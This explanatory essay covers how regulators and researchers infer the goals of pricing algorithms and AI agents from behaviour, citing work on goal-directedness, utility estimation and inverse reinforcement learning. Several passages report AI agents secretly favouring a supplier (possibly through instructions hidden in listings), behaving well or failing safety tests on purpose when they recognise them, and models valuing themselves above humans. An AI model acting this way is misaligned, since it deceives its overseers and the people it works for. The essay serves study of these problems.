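Some US states have changed what a plaintiff must show. California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", defined as a method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing anyone into following the algorithm's recommendations. It also allows plaintiffs under the state's antitrust act to begin a case without alleging facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently. This should make it easier for plaintiffs with only economic evidence to reach the stage at which they can demand records.

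New York's law, passed in 2025, applies to landlords that knowingly or recklessly set rents on the recommendation of software that collects and processes data from two or more landlords. An investigator would need to trace the data, but not infer an objective from the rents. Enforcement is uncertain. RealPage won a preliminary injunction against the law, and the state's attorney general has asked the court to lift it, according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*.

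British investigators are also focusing on the flow of information. In its hotel investigation, the Competition and Markets Authority suspects that information passed through a data analytics company's software. Mohan reports that the authority had named algorithmic collusion as a priority and said it was "watching and learning" from the American cases. Opening an investigation does not mean the authority has found a breach.

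The European Commission's guidelines on Article 102, adopted on 3 September 2026 to replace guidance from 2009, come closest to treating the software's own behaviour as the issue. The Culled Criterion's *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026) summarises the conditions for finding several firms dominant together without an agreement. The firms must be able to settle on a common price, which a platform's or supplier's algorithm can help them do even if their costs and products differ. Each firm must be able to see whether the others are keeping to that price. There must also be a credible deterrent to price cuts, and rivals and customers must be too weak to disrupt the arrangement.

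Each condition requires different evidence. Public prices can show that sellers have settled on a common level, and the speed of their reactions can show that they monitor each other. The Commission would need an estimate of demand to assess whether customers could disrupt the arrangement. The deterrent is the hardest to establish from outside. If no seller has ever cut its price, the Commission would have to query the programs or find documents in which someone explained how the programs would respond to a cut.

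## Inferring the goals of AI agents from what they do

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code or placing orders. People outside the company that built it often see only the traces these actions leave, not the agent's code, internal states or instructions. A regulator looking at prices is in much the same position.

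Economists studying pricing had four advantages that an observer of AI agents may lack. Sellers' payoffs were in money. Economists could estimate what other prices would have earned. Changes in costs, taxes or competition shifted the sellers' incentives. Economists had only a few explanations to compare, mainly that sellers maximised their own profit or their joint profit. An observer of an AI agent that buys goods for a company still has all four advantages, so this case shows how well the methods work on AI agents when conditions are good.

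### A hypothetical purchasing agent

Suppose a company's AI agent buys parts from two suppliers, A and B, in orders of about $1,000. For each order, the agent's log records both quotes, the order's urgency and the supplier chosen. The company suspects the agent favours A, perhaps because A paid the agent's developer or hid instructions to AI agents in its product listings.

When the two quotes are equal, the agent buys from A 82% of the time, but this figure alone does not show how much more it would pay for A. An agent that would pay up to $30 more for A would produce the same 82% as one that would pay up to $15 more but chooses twice as consistently. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) points out that estimating a trade-off in money from choices between two options requires variation in price and a fitted model of choice.

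Suppose the quotes do vary. A's share of orders falls to 50% when A costs $30 more than B, and to 18% when it costs $60 more. A standard choice model fits these figures:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^((A's extra price − premium) / noise)),

with a premium of $30 and noise of $20. The agent therefore acts as if buying from A were worth an extra $30.

Whether that serves the company depends on how much more A is worth than B. Company records show that A delivers late on 2% of orders and B on 5%, and that a late delivery typically costs $400. A's better record is therefore worth 3% of $400, or $12 an order. The other $18 could be favouritism. But the agent might have concluded from old reviews that B delivers late on 9.5% of orders, which would make A seem worth exactly $30 more than B.

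The company can tell these explanations apart if the cost of a late delivery varies. A delay costs only $100 for parts that are already in stock, but $1,000 for parts that hold up production. The table shows the premium the agent would pay for A under each explanation.

| Why the agent prefers A | Delay costs $100 | Delay costs $400 | Delay costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the company and knows the true rates | $3 | $12 | $30 |
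| Serves the company but thinks B is late 9.5% of the time | $7.50 | $30 | $75 |
| Knows the true rates but favours A by $18 | $21 | $30 | $48 |

The company could not tell the mistaken agent from the biased one by examining only $400 orders, no matter how many it had. It could tell them apart with about 300 orders at each of the other two levels, if A's quotes were spread evenly from $40 below B's to $100 above. Each estimated premium would then be accurate to within about $8.

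Even this test leaves some explanations open. If the agent wrongly believed that each of B's invoices cost an extra $18 to process, its premium would match the last row exactly. The company could check this by giving the agent the correct figures. If the premium then fell to $12, the mistaken belief was the cause. Otherwise, the agent might be biased or just bad at using new information.

The company probably wouldn't discover the bias from its accounts. Without noise, the biased agent would make the wrong choice on typical orders only when A's quote was between $12 and $30 above B's. This happens on about one order in eight, with an average loss of $9, so the bias costs the company about 0.1% of its spending.

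A general test of rationality would not reveal the bias either. Krishnamurthy's test checks whether choices fit some fixed objective, and an agent that consistently values A's goods at an extra $18 would pass. His work on probing is more useful here because it shows that an observer who can set the conditions an agent faces can choose them to make the test's errors less likely. The company could rerun old orders with invented quotes that differ by close to the suspected premiums, where the agent's choices are most informative.

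### Agents that do other work

Most agents' work has no natural price. An agent that answers a company's email trades speed against accuracy and discretion, and an observer may see that it gave up some accuracy without knowing whether it gave up too much. Researchers have asked language models to put numbers on what a person wants, based on that person's own description. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* tested whether such numbers fit a single stable scale in dollars and found that they did not. A positive result would have applied only to the items and wordings tested.

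It is also harder to know what an agent's other options would have achieved. A demand curve shows this for a seller, but for an agent the observer needs to know what the agent itself expected, and past behaviour may not reveal this. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It knows that one succeeds in 60% of ordinary patients and the other in 40%. Now suppose every patient also takes a drug that changes their blood pressure.

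| Success rate | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either model of the disease | 60% | 40% |
| All patients take the drug, model 1 | 80% | 20% |
| All patients take the drug, model 2 | 40% | 80% |

Both models of the disease fit all the observations, but they imply opposite treatments for the new patients. The observer cannot predict what the AI will do without knowing which model it has learned, even though its goal is known and it pursues that goal perfectly. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a choice in a new setting. Roughly, the new circumstances must already have been common in the data. Predicting from an inferred reward has a similar weakness because, as Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the observer must first choose a normalisation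 that the behaviour does not determine.

Variation in incentives may be easier to obtain for AI agents than for firms. Nobody can rerun a petrol station's day with a different competitor nearby, but an evaluator can run many copies of an agent from the same starting point and change one fact. Public records of agents at work are plentiful. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) collected 345,667 of them from 21 benchmarks and analysed 27,803, covering 80 models. It found stable patterns of behaviour that came from the model, after allowing for the task and the software connecting the model to its tools. These patterns could be habits rather than signs of goals.

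The main difficulty with experiments is that an agent may recognise them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system with goals its developers did not intend could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when that served those goals. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use.

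Finally, an AI agent's behavior has no short list of possible explanations. Economists could compare two models of conduct because a firm's owners almost always want profit. An agent might be trying to follow its instructions, win its user's approval, or get something its training happened to reward, or it might have no consistent goal at all. Knowing its instructions is not enough to identify its goal, since language models given the same pricing prompt settled on very different prices. The purchasing example was manageable largely because the company already suspected a particular supplier.

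### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

An observer who does not know an agent's goal can first ask whether any goal explains its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base their measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. They take a possible goal and predict how an agent pursuing it would act, allowing for any level of competence. The score is

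average log-probability of the observed actions under that prediction − average log-probability under random choice.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese, or always away from it, would get the maximum score of 0.69, because the score rises with predictability in either direction.

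MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. As they made the agent act more randomly, its score fell towards zero. The score also fell when they enlarged the goal area, although the agent still behaved optimally. Many different behaviours achieve an easy goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. For the same reason, an observer learns little about a purchasing agent's loyalty from orders where the favoured supplier is also the cheapest.

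The result depends heavily on what the observer thinks to measure. A study of the purchasing agent that recorded prices and delivery dates, but not suppliers' names, would miss a goal that concerned the supplier. But if the "goal" can be to perform exactly the actions the agent takes, any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score. The measure also cannot be calculated from records of behaviour alone, because the researcher has to run other policies in the same environment.

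Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address a different problem, which is that an agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not use it. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − result of random choice) / (best result its abilities allow − result of random choice).

Researchers gave language models simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall and asked them to build the tallest tower they could from two. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, with a typical error of 10% each time. To find out what a model was capable of, the researchers also had it estimate the height of a single block as a separate task. With four blocks, a random pair is 15 cm tall on average and the best pair 17 cm. If a model measures well enough to reach 16.8 cm but builds only 16.2 cm, it scores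 0.67, because it gained 1.2 cm over a random pair when it could have gained 1.8 cm.

Most of the eight models fell short of a full score on some tasks, usually because they took too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but did not close it. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking.

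The method assumes that a model does its best on the small tasks, and it tests only the goal stated in the prompt. A low score could mean that the model was pursuing a different goal, such as finishing quickly, which its training may have rewarded.

### Estimating what a model values from its choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did not start from a particular goal. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They repeated each question with the options in both orders and gave every outcome a utility, a number for how much the model seems to value it. The utility varies randomly around an average, and

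chance of preferring x to y = Φ((average utility of x − average utility of y) / √(variance of x + variance of y)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model prefers x about 84% of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted this formula better and contradicted each other less. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they get larger, and that some are alarming, with some models valuing themselves above humans.

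Critics have questioned how stable these values are. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that results from earlier questionnaires changed with the language of the prompt and the order of the questions, but that the utilities found by Mazeika and colleagues survived rephrasing and translation into seven languages. However, it argues that the context in which a model is deployed reshapes its preferences, which is a harder test than rewording a question. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work finding that apparent consistency depends strongly on how researchers ask, and that models' stated preferences often differ from their choices. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests coherence more strictly by turning outcomes from the original list into series of versions that get steadily better or worse. A coherent model should always prefer the better version.

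A more basic question is whether the utilities affect what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) estimated utilities for seven models, and these correctly predicted 94% of choices not used in the estimation. They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. That outcome was near the top of the model's own ranking in one version and near the bottom in the other. Other language models judged the two entries without knowing which was which.

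| What differed between the two prompts | Entry that the judges compared | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own ranking of the outcome | High-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | With the appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome or none | Harmful outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from 50%, which would mean no difference, but the other three show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of goals that guide behaviour elsewhere. Their result is convincing for this kind of incentive, but a model may have treated the imaginary sponsor's promise as irrelevant to its writing. Slama and colleagues, whom they cite, found that models' preferences did predict their advice about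 donations and which requests they refused.

The last row shows that the models did worse work when success would have funded something harmful, although nobody had told them to. A company that knew only how the models generally ranked outcomes, as shown in the first row, would not have predicted this.

Researchers can estimate a model's values from its decisions on a task rather than from hypothetical rankings. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to medical diagnosis, where a model can wrongly diagnose a healthy patient, miss a disease, or defer the decision. The method, which comes from the economics of consumer choice, estimates how heavily the model weighs each error relative to the others.

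The researchers also had to know what the model believed. If a model diagnoses a disease whenever the actual probability is above 20%, and it estimates that probability correctly, it treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. But if it overestimates the risk and believes that patients at that threshold have a 50% chance of being ill, it treats the two errors as equally bad. So Yamin and colleagues asked each model for the probability separately and checked that their results did not depend much on how they asked. The same problem arose with the purchasing agent, because its premium depended on how often it thought B was late.

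One study tested two settings of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four medical problems. The models' decisions were substantially but not perfectly consistent with fixed weights. All the models struggled to describe the weights that explained their decisions, or to adopt different ones when instructed. For an outsider, asking a model about its priorities is therefore a poor substitute for observing its decisions.

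### Recovering a reward from a trained model

Inverse reinforcement learning is easiest to check on a model whose reward is already known. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text, using a reward from a separate program that scored toxicity. They then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs.

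The researchers paired non-toxic text from the trained model with toxic text from the same model before this training, and looked for a scoring rule that rated the non-toxic text higher. The rule was a weighted sum of the numbers that the language model uses internally to represent a text. The recovered rules correctly classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic 84% of the time for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. When the researchers used a recovered rule to train a fresh copy of the smaller model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 5.6% to 4.1%, about the same as with the original reward.

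The method therefore recovered a useful measure of toxicity, but not necessarily the reward itself. The larger model's rule was slightly better at identifying toxic text than the reward used in training, so the two cannot be identical. The smaller model also produced eight rules that classified text about equally well but scored it differently. Some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text, which is an example of the problem that many rewards fit the same behaviour.

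An outsider investigating a commercial model would face two further obstacles. The method requires text from the model before the training in question, which developers rarely release. The investigator would also need to know what the model had been trained to pursue in order to choose which examples to compare. The researchers knew that the training concerned toxicity and sorted their examples accordingly.

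### Is behaviour enough?

For many purposes, an agent's behaviour matters more than its goal. If the purchasing agent costs the company money, the company can replace it whether the cause was bribery or an old review. Competition law similarly bans agreements regardless of what a pricing program maximises. Harm to other people also comes from the agent's behaviour, whatever its goal. But somebody has to notice the harm, and a bias that costs 0.1% of spending is easy to miss.

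Others argue that behaviour alone cannot establish a goal. Arghal and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate simple mazes to a goal square. The model chose the best available move 97% of the time on the smallest mazes and 79% of the time on the largest. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, but an observer who saw only its moves might conclude that its goal was to collect keys.

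To find out why an AI agent made mistakes in a maze, researchers trained a small network called a probe to reconstruct the maze from the agent's internal activity. The reconstructed mazes were only about 70% accurate, but an average of 58% of the agent's mistaken moves would have been correct in them. The agent may therefore have been trying to reach the goal while misrepresenting the maze, which researchers could not have inferred from its moves alone.

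This evidence also has limits. Two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so some mistaken moves would match a faulty map by chance. The real maze predicted the agent's moves better than the reconstructed one, at about 87% against 83%. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction, which reduced the agent's imprecise information about location to a single square. They could change the agent's behaviour only by altering its internal activity in every layer of the network at once, so they have not shown that the particular signals they read caused its moves.

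The case for internal access is strongest when an evaluator needs to predict how an agent will act in new circumstances. In Bellot and colleagues' medical example, two agents with identical records and the same goal can act in opposite ways when circumstances change, and more records of the same kind would not help. An evaluator could test an agent in new circumstances, but only in those it thought of, and the agent might recognise the test. Internal access does not guarantee an answer either. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues thought that goals read from a network's internal workings might be more reliable in new circumstances, but that research on reading them was at an early stage and behavioural methods were more practical for the time being.
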